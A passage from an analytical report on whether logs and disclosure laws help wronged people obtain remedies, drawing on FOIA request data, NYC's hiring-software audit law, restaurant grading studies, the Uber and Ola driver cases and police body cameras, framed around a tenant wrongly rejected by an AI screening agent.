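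The comparison fails because the two kinds of record describe different things. A cadastral map shows the villagers' land but not the surveyor's conduct. Miller's log describes the company's agent as well as the weaker party, so it could be evidence against the company that holds it. Scott's officials also collected mostly static facts that were easy to add up, whereas a log is a dated sequence of actions in one person's case and may preserve details that a summary would drop.

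A closer precedent is that persecutors' records sometimes later became evidence against them. Seltzer and Anderson describe how statistics were used in the trials of Nazi war criminals and at the international tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. Proof that the perpetrators worked from population data can also show that the killing was organised, which is a central element of a crime against humanity. Those courts could try the defendants only because they had lost power. The screening company is already subject to the courts, so in principle Miller could use its log against it while it is still in business.

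This gives the company an incentive that tax-collecting states did not have. A king gained by knowing more about his subjects, and a land register contained little that could embarrass him. The screening company also gains from keeping data on applicants, which may improve its product, but evidence of its own carelessness is mostly a liability. It can easily keep the applicant data and discard that evidence. The applicant's data arrives in the agent's search results, while the human approval needs its own field, which the OpenTelemetry conventions for tool calls do not include. The landlord might still want the approval times to check up on the lettings manager. But if the company stores the eviction matches for years and deletes the instructions, search terms and approvals after a month, its log will be much like a land register, and Scott's argument will apply fully.

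## The case that the effect depends on who can act on the information

Suppose the screening company keeps its whole log, including the search terms and approvals, and a law lets Joan Miller read it. The log would no longer resemble Scott's land registers, but on a third view it might still change nothing, because a record's effect depends on whether its readers can act on it and whether anyone has to respond when they do.

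The most detailed evidence comes from laws that make organisations publish facts about themselves. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, call this *targeted transparency*, which means a legal duty to publish specific facts in a standard form so that people change their choices. Examples include nutrition labels and rollover ratings for cars. Freedom-of-information laws, by contrast, open government files in general and leave people to look for what they need. Fung and colleagues, who began as sceptics, examined 18 targeted policies and concluded that some were costly failures and others clearly worked.

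### How publishing a fact can change behaviour

In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) divide the mechanism into six steps, which they call the *action cycle*. A transparency law makes an organisation release new information. The people who use the information take it in and then act differently. The organisation notices the change and then responds. Restaurants in Los Angeles County, for example, have had to display their latest hygiene grade (A, B or C) in the window since 1998. A diner who sees a C can eat elsewhere, and an owner who loses customers has a reason to clean the kitchen.

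People can also respond in ways that lawmakers did not want. Nutrition labels, for example, could lead shoppers to buy cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, which would not reduce heart disease. Publishing facts about individuals carries a worse risk. American states publish the addresses of released sex offenders so that neighbours can take precautions, but some people have used the addresses to harass or, in several cases, murder the offenders.

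Fung and colleagues argue that information changes behaviour only when it fits into decisions people already make. People must want the information, understand it, and have it in front of them when they choose. A letter grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions, while an online database of inspection reports reaches only the few diners who think to look. Fung and colleagues used published research to rate eight American policies.

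| Policy | Rating | Who acted on the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company financial reports | Highly effective | Investors, helped by analysts and advisers |
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Highly effective | Diners |
| Mortgage lending data by race, gender and income | Highly effective | Community groups and bank regulators |
| Nutrition labels | Moderately effective | Mainly educated shoppers with an interest in health |
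| Toxic pollution reports | Moderately effective | Mainly legislators and regulators |
| Safety sheets on workplace chemicals | Moderately effective | Mainly employers that buy chemicals, and some unions |
| Hospital reports on heart surgery | Ineffective | Few patients |
| Notices of factory closures | Ineffective | Workers, after the company had already decided |

The mortgage data is the closest to Miller's situation, because a family that a bank has turned down has little power over the bank. Few such families studied the figures, but community groups used them to build public cases against particular banks. The banks had a reason to negotiate, because regulators considered whether a bank had met local credit needs before approving a merger. These groups were *intermediaries*, a term that covers any union, lawyer, journalist, researcher or advocacy group that uses records on behalf of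 others.

Chemical safety sheets are an example of disclosure where intermediaries are scarce. Workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained, and in one analysis only 51% of the sheets were at least partly accurate in every section. All the documented cases in which disclosure and training made a difference came from workplaces with a union, and more than 90% of private-sector workplaces had no union. Yet in one early survey, 30% of employers had switched to safer chemicals, perhaps because they feared lawsuits. Their workers may have been safer even if they never read the sheets, which partly supports the view that overseers will protect everyone else.

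These ratings aren't an independent test of the theory, because Fung and colleagues developed it from the same policies. Other researchers have since disputed the best-known success on the list.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles led restaurants to improve their hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and attributed any greater fall in admissions in Los Angeles after grading began to the grades. This inference holds only if admissions in Los Angeles would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the rest of the state.

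Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, argue that it would not have. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California and peaked in 1994. If, for example, an outbreak raises yearly admissions in Los Angeles from 100 to 130 while the north stays at 100, Los Angeles will return to 100 as the outbreak fades. In a study that begins near the peak, any policy introduced in the meantime will appear to have caused a large improvement. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009, added separate records of reported illnesses, and found that the 20% reduction did not hold up.

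In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. The fall in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but they acknowledged that it was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, which had the same outbreak. Grading might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties, which would hide a real benefit. A rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, points out that such spillovers would undermine the original comparison too. It also reports that adding two earlier years of data leaves no evidence that grading affected admissions.

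Ho and colleagues seem to be right, since the nearest counties make the fairest comparison. The grades may still have changed where people ate and how restaurants behaved, but they probably didn't keep many people out of hospital. Similarly, a regulator might report that thousands of people had read their agent logs, but not know whether this had helped any of them get a flat.

### Whether mandated disclosure usually fails

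The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider go much further, arguing that mandated disclosure has generally failed across different areas of policy, according to *Fudging the Nudge*, a law article about restaurant grading. They treated restaurant grades as a welcome exception and a model for better rules. If Ho and colleagues are right, Ben-Shahar and Schneider's general case against mandated disclosure is stronger than they supposed.

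One reason to agree with them is that disclosures take so long to read. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of a New York law on hiring software, cites research finding that reading privacy notices carefully enough to make informed choices would take each person hundreds of hours a year. Someone who applies for twenty flats in a month will not study twenty notices about the AI agents that screen tenants, and would have few alternatives if she did.

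Fung and colleagues accept that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive, but reply that the failures follow a pattern, so lawmakers can often predict them. Hospital reports failed partly because patients seldom plan a hospital stay, have few hospitals to choose from and trust their doctor's advice over a table of figures. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung likewise want to establish when such policies work and when governments should not use them.

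They could also reply that disclosure sometimes works without many readers. Only a few community groups and regulators had to use the mortgage data for it to have an effect. Some chemical manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out. But those manufacturers expected outsiders to see the figures, and some of the reductions reported later came only from new ways of estimating pollution. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's conclusion is therefore convincing for notices that leave each individual to protect herself, but much less so for records that an organised group can use against a company with something to lose.

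### From a record to a remedy

Miller can't punish the landlord by going elsewhere, as a diner can punish a dirty restaurant, because another applicant will take the flat. She needs someone to make the landlord or the screening company reconsider, and seeing the log doesn't guarantee that.

*The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (Fox, 2007) questions the common assumption that transparency produces accountability. Fox argues that transparency works through shame, and that some organisations are shameless. The research service GSDRC divides a government's accountability into *answerability* (citizens can demand reasons for its actions) and *enforceability* (they can penalise it for falling short). The same division applies to companies. The landlord's management company answered Mary Louis by telling her that it did not accept appeals, but she had to go to court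 to get anything more.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford challenge the idea that seeing inside a system amounts to knowing how it works and being able to govern it. According to the summary in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), they argue that openness can even strengthen untrustworthy organisations and weaken the people it exposes. For instance, a company could advertise its thorough logs as proof of fairness while refusing every appeal. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency tools, similarly warns that operators may use labels describing a system's data or privacy practices as cover if they can influence how the labels are produced.

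*SoK* also argues that openness can't replace regulation, because it leaves citizens to demand and analyse data when they lack the time. The paper makes an exception for countries without effective regulation, where public records can help people bypass corrupt official audits. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of the software that Canada uses to sort visa applications, notes that transparency measures often inform auditors, regulators and technical specialists but give too little information to the people whom the decisions affect.

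A simple formula brings these objections together. Take all the people whom an agent has wronged, and let *R* be the share who obtain a remedy by getting hold of the record and using it. Then

*R* = *n* × *a* × *r* × *u* × *f*

where

- *n* is the share of wronged people who are notified, so that they know there is something to ask about;
- *a* is the share of those notified who ask for the record;
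- *r* is the share of those who ask who receive it;
- *u* is the share of those who receive it who understand it well enough to find the error;
- *f* is the share of those who understand it who find a forum that can act, such as a court, a regulator or a complaints office with the power to change the decision.

Each share is calculated only among people who completed the previous step, so the formula holds exactly even if the people who ask are also the most likely to understand the answer.

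*R* cannot be larger than the smallest of the five shares, because no share can exceed 100%. If only one wronged applicant in fifty learns that an agent was involved, at most one in fifty can get a remedy this way, however well the later steps work. Improving the other steps has little effect. Raising a share from 90% to 100% increases *R* by only a ninth, while raising one from 2% to 20% multiplies it by ten.

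Miller would probably fail at the first step, because the email rejecting her didn't mention an agent or an eviction. If somebody told her, she could make a *first-person request* for the records held about her, but the company might refuse or might already have deleted them. She could easily understand this log, since it contains two dates of birth 27 years apart, but most people might be unable to follow a log with thousands of entries. She would then need a forum that could act before the landlord let the flat to someone else.

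An intermediary can help with several steps at once. A tenants' union that has heard from thirty rejected applicants knows that there is a problem, what to request and which lawyer to call. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) makes the more general point that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a "critical audience", people able and willing to question it.

The formula does not count help that people receive without asking. If a regulator searches the logs, finds all 90 mismatched applicants and orders new decisions, most of them will benefit without taking any of the five steps. The formula also omits the mistakes a company avoids because it fears exposure. Supporters of logging expect both benefits, but the formula measures only what affected people can do for themselves, with or without an intermediary.

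### New York's law on hiring software

New York City has tried to protect job applicants through disclosure. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses software to score or rank candidates for jobs or promotions must commission an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates. Disclosure was meant to lead candidates to avoid biased systems and employers to buy fairer ones.

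For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

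The evidence doesn't show that most employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies could use identical software and only one would owe its applicants an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said it did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or doesn't use such software. The study's term for this situation is *null compliance*.

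A decision not to disclose a record is hard to interpret, even when everyone knows the record exists. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues studied an Arizona county where restaurants could choose whether to have their hygiene grades posted online. Only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Among A-grade restaurants, the better ones were less likely to post their grade, apparently because they were confident enough not to bother.

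The New York reports that did appear gave 386 impact ratios, each comparing how often the software favoured one group with how often it favoured the group that did best. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and only nine of the 386 fell below it. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail this test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid a bad result, but publishing one could give evidence to somebody suing under other discrimination laws, so an employer's lawyers might well consider it less risky not to publish.

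A candidate who found a report could do little with it. None of the reports contained enough information to help someone decide whether to apply. The law doesn't require employers to offer a human assessment instead, unless another law does, and it gives candidates no right to sue. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints to find violations, and the researchers knew of no complaints.

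Two years later, the department's own checks were still missing problems. The New York State Comptroller audited its work in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has since promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

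Local Law 144 was weak at both ends of the formula, because few candidates could learn that software had judged them, and those who did had no forum of their own. A more rigorous audit in between would have helped them very little. But this is only indirect evidence about logs, because audits contain statistics about groups, while a log might show a rejected candidate what went wrong in her own case.

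### What this predicts for agent logs

The screening company can act on the log much more easily than Miller can. It already knows the log exists, doesn't have to ask for it, has engineers who can read it, and can change the search itself. The landlord can act on it almost as easily if the product shows individual runs. The conditional position therefore predicts that if a law requires only logs, they will mainly help whoever runs the agent, even if nobody intends that.

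This view also predicts that more detailed logs won't help Miller until somebody tells her they exist, and that telling her won't help much until somebody can reopen the decision. Tenants with a union or a legal aid office should do better than those without one, even with identical logs. If a law lets anyone request logs, organisations with staff to file the requests may use it most, as businesses do with the US Freedom of Information Act.

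Researchers could test these predictions. Suppose one state makes screening companies keep full logs but gives applicants neither notice nor access, while a similar state provides both. Testers who share names with evicted tenants could apply for flats in each state. If wrongful rejections fell as far in the first state as in the second, and as many of the remaining mistakes were corrected, then overseers would not need pressure from the people affected, and Chan and colleagues would have been right to expect so much of visibility. Suppose instead that a state told every rejected applicant the reason, handed over the log and set up a tribunal that could keep a flat available. If wronged applicants still rarely won, that would favour the more suspicious view that institutions use records to their own advantage whatever rights the law provides.

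The conditional position could be made to fit any result, because its defenders can almost always find a weak step after a failure. The position is worth believing only if they name the weak step in advance and strengthening it increases the share of wronged people who obtain a remedy.

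## Who asks for records when the law allows it

One of these predictions is that if anyone may request a record, organisations with staff to file requests will use the right most. Decades of data from the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) bear on it. The act, which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone ask a federal agency for any record, for any reason. The agency has 20 working days to respond and can withhold material under nine exemptions, including those for classified documents and other people's privacy. Journalists lobbied for the law for a decade, and members of Congress expected the press to use it vigorously on the public's behalf.

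Journalists now make less than 3% of federal records requests, according to an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the law professor Margaret Kwoka. In earlier studies, she tried to find out who makes the rest.

### Businesses at the regulators

Agencies log the requests they receive, typically with the date, the requester's name, the subject and the outcome. These logs are government records, so anyone can ask for them. For *FOIA, Inc* (2016), Kwoka classified the requesters in six agencies' 2013 logs, counting as commercial anyone who used the law to further a profit-making aim. At four of the agencies, businesses made most of the requests.

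| Agency | Commercial share | What businesses often wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 69% | Exhibits to company filings, once their confidentiality expired, and investigation files on companies that a client might buy |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 75% | Inspection reports |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 79% | Environmental records for a property, before a sale |
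| Defense Logistics Agency | 96% | Summaries of bids for government contracts |

Kwoka's *Inside FOIA, Inc* (2016), a short follow-up, at one point gives the FDA's share as 85%. That must be a slip, because the same article later puts it at "a full three-quarters", and slides from a later Kwoka talk give 74.9%. Classifying requesters also involves some judgement. Kwoka's *First-Person FOIA* (2018) acknowledges that the news media made either 3% or 23% of requests at the SEC, depending on how one classifies a single requester.

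Some of the most frequent requesters are *information resellers*, companies that request the same kind of record hundreds or thousands of times a year and sell access to the collection, usually at prices that only businesses will pay. Taxpayers bear most of the cost. The FDA spent $33.6 million on FOIA in the 2013 fiscal year and recovered $328,438 from commercial requesters, or about 1%. A reply that no records exist can also be worth money. If the SEC has no investigation file on a company, a prospective buyer learns that the purchase is less risky.

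The prediction holds at these agencies. If a similar law let anyone request the screening company's logs, the most active requester might well be a firm that sells data on tenants.

### Noncitizens and their own files

Agencies that make decisions about individuals get requests from very different people. For the 2018 study, Kwoka asked 22 agencies for their request logs from the 2015 fiscal year. Only six sent usable ones, and she added three immigration agencies that had published theirs. Many of the subjects in the published logs were blacked out, because agencies hide the subject of a request when it is a private individual. Kwoka reasoned that a stranger could not obtain a private individual's file, so a blacked-out subject almost always means that the person concerned, or someone acting for that person, made the request.

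At Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), 98,928 of 100,762 requests had a blacked-out subject. The share was 99% at US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which handles visas and naturalisation. At the border agency, 97% of the subjects were listed only as "under Agency review", so that figure is more of a guess.

These first-person requests are the most common kind across the federal government. Kwoka's slides cover 60 agencies that received 73% of all requests in the 2016 fiscal year. People seeking their own records made 67% of those agencies' requests, businesses 8% and the news media 2%, with 23% unidentified. Over 95% of requests to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the three immigration agencies, come from noncitizens who want their own files. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) counts a record 1.7 million requests in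 the 2025 fiscal year, 60% of them to Homeland Security.

Noncitizens ask for their records because the government is about to make an important decision about them and has a file they haven't seen. Luangrath (2026), in *Between A (Limestone) Rock and a Hard Place*, describes a network of old mines near Kansas City that holds more than twenty million "Alien Files". The files contain visas, birth certificates, arrest records and internal correspondence. The government's lawyer often arrives at a deportation hearing with the complete file. The noncitizen has no formal right to demand it from the other side, so they must submit a FOIA request like any member of the public.

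The contents of a record can determine what a person should do next. Lawyers told Kwoka about clients who had been sent back across the border and never knew what procedure officials had used. If it was a voluntary return, the client may still be able to get a green card, but she has to leave the United States to apply. If it was a formal removal, she may be ineligible, and she could lose her home for good by leaving.

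Few noncitizens make these requests alone. Only 28% of the requests to ICE came from people who listed no organisation. Sixty-seven organisations made more than 100 requests each, and all of them appear to be law firms. The busiest, with 871 requests, seems to have had two partners. The New York Times made one request to ICE that year. Intermediaries matter, which fits the conditional position, but the typical one is a small firm with a paying client, and the public learns nothing about the agency from most of its requests.

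The prediction that organisations make most requests therefore holds where people have little personal reason to ask, but individuals outnumber organisations where a decision about someone's future can depend on a file.

But some first-person requests help the stronger party. More than 95% of requests to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates discrimination at work, were for the file on a particular complaint. Kwoka reasons that workers or their lawyers must make most of these. But employers can also request the file once a worker sues, and four of the five largest requesters, Ogletree Deakins, Littler Mendelson, Fisher & Phillips and Seyfarth Shaw, are law firms known for defending employers. At the Veterans Health Administration, the largest requester was a company that collects medical records for insurers. Kwoka counts its requests as first-person because the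 applicants for insurance have authorised them, but the insurer reads the records and sets the price. A landlord could similarly require applicants to obtain the logs of earlier screenings and hand them over.

### Files that arrive after the decision

WM, a Salvadoran man, was facing deportation from California when his lawyer requested his file on 22 April 2014. The lawyer needed to show that WM had registered in time for Temporary Protected Status, which would have let him stay. While they waited, the lawyer asked one court after another to halt the deportation. An immigration court agreed about a week after the government had deported him. The file arrived on 21 June and showed that USCIS had ended his protected status by mistake.

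Kwoka takes this case from a brief by an association of immigration lawyers, which had an interest in choosing a striking one. But all seven immigration lawyers she interviewed had received files too late to help a client. Lawyers with detained clients almost never got an answer before the case ended, because the courts hear those cases faster. One said some clients accepted deportation rather than stay in detention while they waited to learn whether they had a defence.

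The files also arrive incomplete. A lawyer writing in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) describes an asylum seeker's request that produced eight unredacted pages and 14 heavily redacted ones, while the department withheld another 31. More pages arrived within days of a lawsuit. But most people can't sue, and the lawyers Kwoka interviewed thought challenging a refusal was rarely worthwhile, because neither they nor their clients could afford a second dispute.

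Cheap appeals change this behaviour. Kwoka also interviewed journalists in Mexico, where an independent commission called INAI decided about 20,000 appeals a year and sided with the requester in more than three-quarters of them. Two of the journalists said they appealed nearly every time they got less than they wanted. (Mexico abolished INAI in 2025, so this arrangement depended on the government's tolerance.)

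American courts have tried to speed up access to records. In a 2019 ruling published on FindLaw, a federal judge found that noncitizens across the country faced significant delays that harmed their immigration cases. In December 2020 he ordered USCIS to substantially comply with the legal deadlines, clear its backlog within 60 days and report to the court every quarter, according to the American Immigration Council's *Whistleblower Report Reveals USCIS Is Circumventing Court Order on Immigrants' Access*.

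Five years later, an official at the agency's records centre alleged that its leaders were manufacturing compliance. The Government Accountability Project (2025), which represents whistleblowers, filed the disclosure on his behalf. Once a request is closed, it no longer counts as late. Between mid-September and mid-December 2024, USCIS closed 5,427 requests because the requester had supplied inaccurate information, and in the same three months of 2025 it closed 41,918, Government Executive (2025) reported from the disclosure. It closed some because the requester gave a parent's surnames more fully than the agency had recorded them, even though the file number matched.

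These are one official's allegations, and a stricter identity check could have an honest purpose. But requests to Homeland Security as a whole rose by only about 12% in the 2025 fiscal year, which can hardly explain a nearly eightfold rise in rejections. This case gives strong grounds for suspicion of record holders, because the agency could still decide what counted as a valid request even with a legal duty, a deadline and a judge watching it.

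The delays may get worse. More than 600 information specialists have left the federal government since the start of the second Trump administration, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*. The Department of Homeland Security plans to use AI to find and redact sensitive passages. Critics told FedScoop that a system trained on agencies' past responses would redact too much, as the agencies already do.

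### Whether openness has changed sides

The legal scholar David Pozen sees such failures as part of a longer history. The central idea of his *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (2018) comes from another scholar, Jack Balkin, who used *ideological drift* to describe how an idea associated with one political programme becomes substantially associated with an opposing one. In 1896, for example, a judge called the US Constitution "color-blind" to attack racial segregation. A century later, conservatives quoted him to oppose programmes meant to help the groups that segregation had harmed.

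Pozen argues that transparency has shifted in a similar way. Reformers in the early twentieth century and again in the 1960s and 1970s wanted openness to restrain big business and make government more trusted and more equal. Today people more often invoke it to limit government and regulation. FOIA contributes to this because it applies to public agencies but not to private companies. Regulated companies use requests, and the threat of lawsuits, to slow down the agencies that supervise them. Some political groups file requests to harass officials, including climate scientists. Judges generally defer to the national security agencies, so the burden of FOIA falls on agencies that protect health, workers and the environment rather than on the most secretive parts of government.

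Something similar could happen with agent logs. If the public could request logs from a housing regulator's AI agents but not from a landlord's, landlords would learn how the regulator picks its targets and tenants would learn nothing about landlords.

Businesses were already heavy users of FOIA in the 1970s. A 1972 survey found that businesses and law firms made nearly half of requests, and a 1978 government study found that they made 58%. Perhaps the reformers' hopes were unrealistic from the start. This is a fair objection to Pozen about who uses FOIA, but it doesn't refute his claim, which is mainly about the political causes that transparency now serves.

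Kwoka offers a better defence of FOIA. Outsiders choose which records to request and a court can order their release, whereas leaks and voluntary publication depend on what insiders want the public to know. ProPublica, a news organisation, used FOIA to obtain letters in which the federal health department closed investigations into breaches of patient privacy. The letters showed that the department rarely fined anyone, even repeat offenders. This supports firmer regulation, which the early reformers wanted.

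Pozen grants that FOIA still serves such causes, but finds little good evidence that it has improved government overall. The political scientist Gregory Michener, whom he cites, argues that the benefits of transparency are too diffuse, indirect and slow for standard methods to detect. Michener may be right, since a request log wouldn't show that an official behaved well because a journalist might ask for records. But the missing evidence is equally consistent with FOIA doing nothing.

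The noncitizens' requests are the most serious difficulty for Pozen's account. He says they raise no concern about corporate capture, but he counts them against the law because they serve private interests and may crowd out journalists. Kwoka largely agrees. That is the right way to count them when judging whether the public can supervise its government. But this report asks whose ability to act a record increases, and a woman who uses her own file to avoid a wrongful deportation has gained the same kind of power that agent logs are supposed to give Joan Miller. Pozen's account fits the SEC and the EPA well, but at Homeland Security the main problem is that people with good reasons to ask get too little information and get it too late.

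### The Uber and Ola drivers

FOIA does not cover private companies, but European data protection law gives people a right to the personal data that companies hold about them. A group of drivers, most of them British, used this right in Amsterdam against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. A driver's own data shows his trips and ratings, but not whether the app offers other drivers better work. The drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit founded by former Uber driver James Farrar, therefore supported their requests and lawsuits, partly so that drivers could pool their data and bargain with it.

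The companies called this an abuse of a right that exists to let individuals check their own data. In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court ruled that drivers could use the right even if they and their union also hoped to gather evidence for other disputes. It ordered Ola to explain how its software made deductions from drivers' earnings but rejected many of the other requests. It also accepted Uber's position that people had made the decisions to dismiss drivers for suspected fraud.

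The appeal court largely sided with the drivers in April 2023. It found that software had in effect made some of those dismissals and that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic. The same could be said of the lettings manager's four-second approval in Miller's case. Uber then failed to disclose everything the court had ordered, and later that year the district court held that it owed €584,000 in penalties.

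The drivers won information that no single driver could realistically have obtained. It took them about three years, with support from a union, a specialist non-profit and experienced lawyers. A driver who lost his account in 2020 had to find other work in the meantime.

### Records that people use and records they ignore

Some systems let people see who has looked at their records. Estonia's data tracker, part of the state's online portal, shows residents which public bodies have looked up their data in participating registers. Since 2003, American patients have been able to ask a hospital or insurer for an account of certain disclosures of their health records, but very few do. When the US health department asked organisations about this in 2010, many of those that replied reported receiving only a handful of requests, or none. In 2011 the department proposed letting patients see the name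 of everyone who had opened their electronic records. Hospitals objected that this would take a great deal of work for something patients hardly ever wanted, and the department eventually dropped the idea.

Such a record may still be useful even if few people ask for it. An Estonian official tempted to look up a neighbour can't know whether the neighbour will check, and that may be enough to stop him. The American accounts deter nosy hospital staff less, because they list disclosures to outsiders but not which staff viewed a file. A patient who suspects that her former husband, a nurse at the hospital, has been reading her file would not find him on the list.

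Unlike most patients, the noncitizens face a decision that the record might change. They also tend to have a lawyer who knows the file exists and routinely requests it. The two usually go together because people hire lawyers when they have something to lose.

People sometimes request records even when they have no open decision at stake. Nearly half of the FOIA requests to the Social Security Administration in the 2015 fiscal year were for original applications for a Social Security card, and Kwoka concludes that most of the agency's requests came from people researching their family history. These people already wanted to know about a particular ancestor, and they didn't have to find out for themselves that the record existed, because genealogy websites named the form to request and linked to the agency's page.

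A rejected tenant like Miller probably has no lawyer or website to tell her that there is a log she can request. She also couldn't wait long for it, and federal agencies took an average of 49 days to process even simple FOIA requests in the 2025 fiscal year. Kwoka suggests that the government should hand over immigration files as part of the case, so that nobody has to ask. For Miller, the equivalent would be a rejection email that listed the 2024 eviction and the other woman's date of birth.

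## Whether people harmed can get records that the other side holds

Noncitizens who request their files at least have a law that requires the government to respond. People who accuse an organisation of harming them may need a record that only the organisation holds, and it may have good reasons to withhold it. American police forces have faced requests for such records since their officers began to wear body cameras. Like Joan Miller's log, the footage shows the conduct of both the stronger party and the person it dealt with, and the stronger party stores it.

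### Police body cameras

Police body cameras spread quickly after an officer in Ferguson, Missouri, killed Michael Brown in 2014 and witnesses disputed the police account. Supporters expected video to settle such disputes and make officers behave better. Prosecutors have also used it against members of the public. For *Body Worn Cameras and the Courts* (2016), Merola, Lum and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 1,005 state prosecutors' offices and received 321 replies. Among offices in areas with cameras, 92.6% had used footage to prosecute a private citizen, and 8.3% had used it to prosecute a police officer.

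Merola and colleagues warn that these percentages are not directly comparable, because prosecutors charge far more citizens than police officers each year. An office that charges 3,000 citizens a year and one officer a decade will probably use a video against a citizen within weeks of the first cameras arriving, but may wait years to use one against an officer. The survey shows that footage had become a routine tool for prosecuting citizens, but it doesn't show that prosecutors spared the police.

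Most of the chief prosecutors expected to benefit from cameras, and 62.7% thought footage would help the prosecution more than the defence. But 66.9% worried that jurors would come to expect a video and would doubt an officer or witness when there wasn't one. If jurors did this, cameras could help some defendants even in cases where nothing was recorded.

A more recent study, *The prosecutor's cut* (2026), covers 29,923 actual prosecutions in a large urban part of Maryland from 2016 to 2022, weighted so that cases with and without footage had similar characteristics. Footage shortened cases and affected how often prosecutors dropped charges, how often defendants pleaded guilty, and the jail or prison sentences that followed those pleas. The effects depended on the type of crime and were strongest when officers had made an arrest on the spot. Either side could gain from these changes, since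 a prosecutor may drop a case because the video contradicts the officer, and a defendant may plead guilty because it contradicts her.

Defendants can usually see police body-camera footage because American prosecutors must share much of their evidence with the defence. The families of people killed by police often have no court case under way, so they depend on the police to release it. In 2023, ProPublica examined 101 killings by police from June 2022 and confirmed that body-camera video existed for 79 of them. More than a year after the deaths, authorities or families had released footage of only 33. ProPublica requested the other 46 videos. Agencies refused or did not reply in 26 cases, sent the footage free in six, and asked for a fee in the other 14. The fees ranged from $19 in one Georgia county to nearly $16,000 in a Florida one.

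Deadlines for releasing police video helped in some places. Akron, Ohio, published footage of the shooting of Jayland Walker under a city law that requires release within a week. The New York police promised to publish video within 30 days, but they released it for only 64 of 380 serious incidents and met the deadline twice. In North Carolina, a family that wants a copy has to petition a judge. Without a court order, relatives can only ask to watch the video at a police station, where the police may choose which parts to show them and the officers involved in the killing are legally allowed to be in the room.

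After New York police officers shot Miguel Richards in 2017, the department published an edited compilation of the footage that stopped when the officers fired. A disability rights lawyer asked for the rest, got refusals and redacted clips, and eventually sued. The department argued that it had blurred the footage to protect the privacy of Richards and his family, although his parents had given affidavits to the lawyer's side. ProPublica also describes a New York policy that let officers facing a complaint watch the footage before they gave a statement.

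Supervisors may see misconduct and still do nothing. In 2017, body cameras in Minneapolis filmed the police officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on the necks of a handcuffed woman and a 14-year-old boy. His supervisors had access to the recordings and cleared him in both cases. Three years later, he murdered George Floyd in the same way. The city released the two videos in April 2023, when a judge ordered it to.

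Cameras might still protect people by changing how officers behave, which researchers have tested in randomised trials. In Rialto, California, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2015) randomly assigned cameras to police shifts for a year. Officers used force about half as often on shifts with cameras, but there were only 25 such incidents in total. A trial in Las Vegas with about 400 officers also found less force and fewer complaints. The largest trial, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), covered 2,224 officers in Washington, D.C., and found no clear effect on force or complaints. Officers without cameras often worked alongside officers with them, which may have hidden a benefit. A 2020 review of 30 studies, led by Cynthia Lum, found that cameras seemed to reduce complaints but had no consistent effect on the use of force.

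Who controls the recording may partly explain these mixed results. Ariel and colleagues (2016) pooled ten trials and found that police use of force fell by 37% where officers followed the rule to film every encounter, but rose by 71% where they chose when to film. This is only suggestive, because the researchers grouped the trials after seeing how officers had behaved.

There is better evidence that cameras help civilians who complain. Çubukçu and colleagues (2021) studied Chicago, where police districts received cameras at different times and a civilian agency investigates serious complaints. Once a district had cameras, investigators closed fewer complaints for lack of evidence and found against officers more often. That fits the view that a record helps the weaker party when someone outside the organisation can see it and rule on the complaint.

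### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

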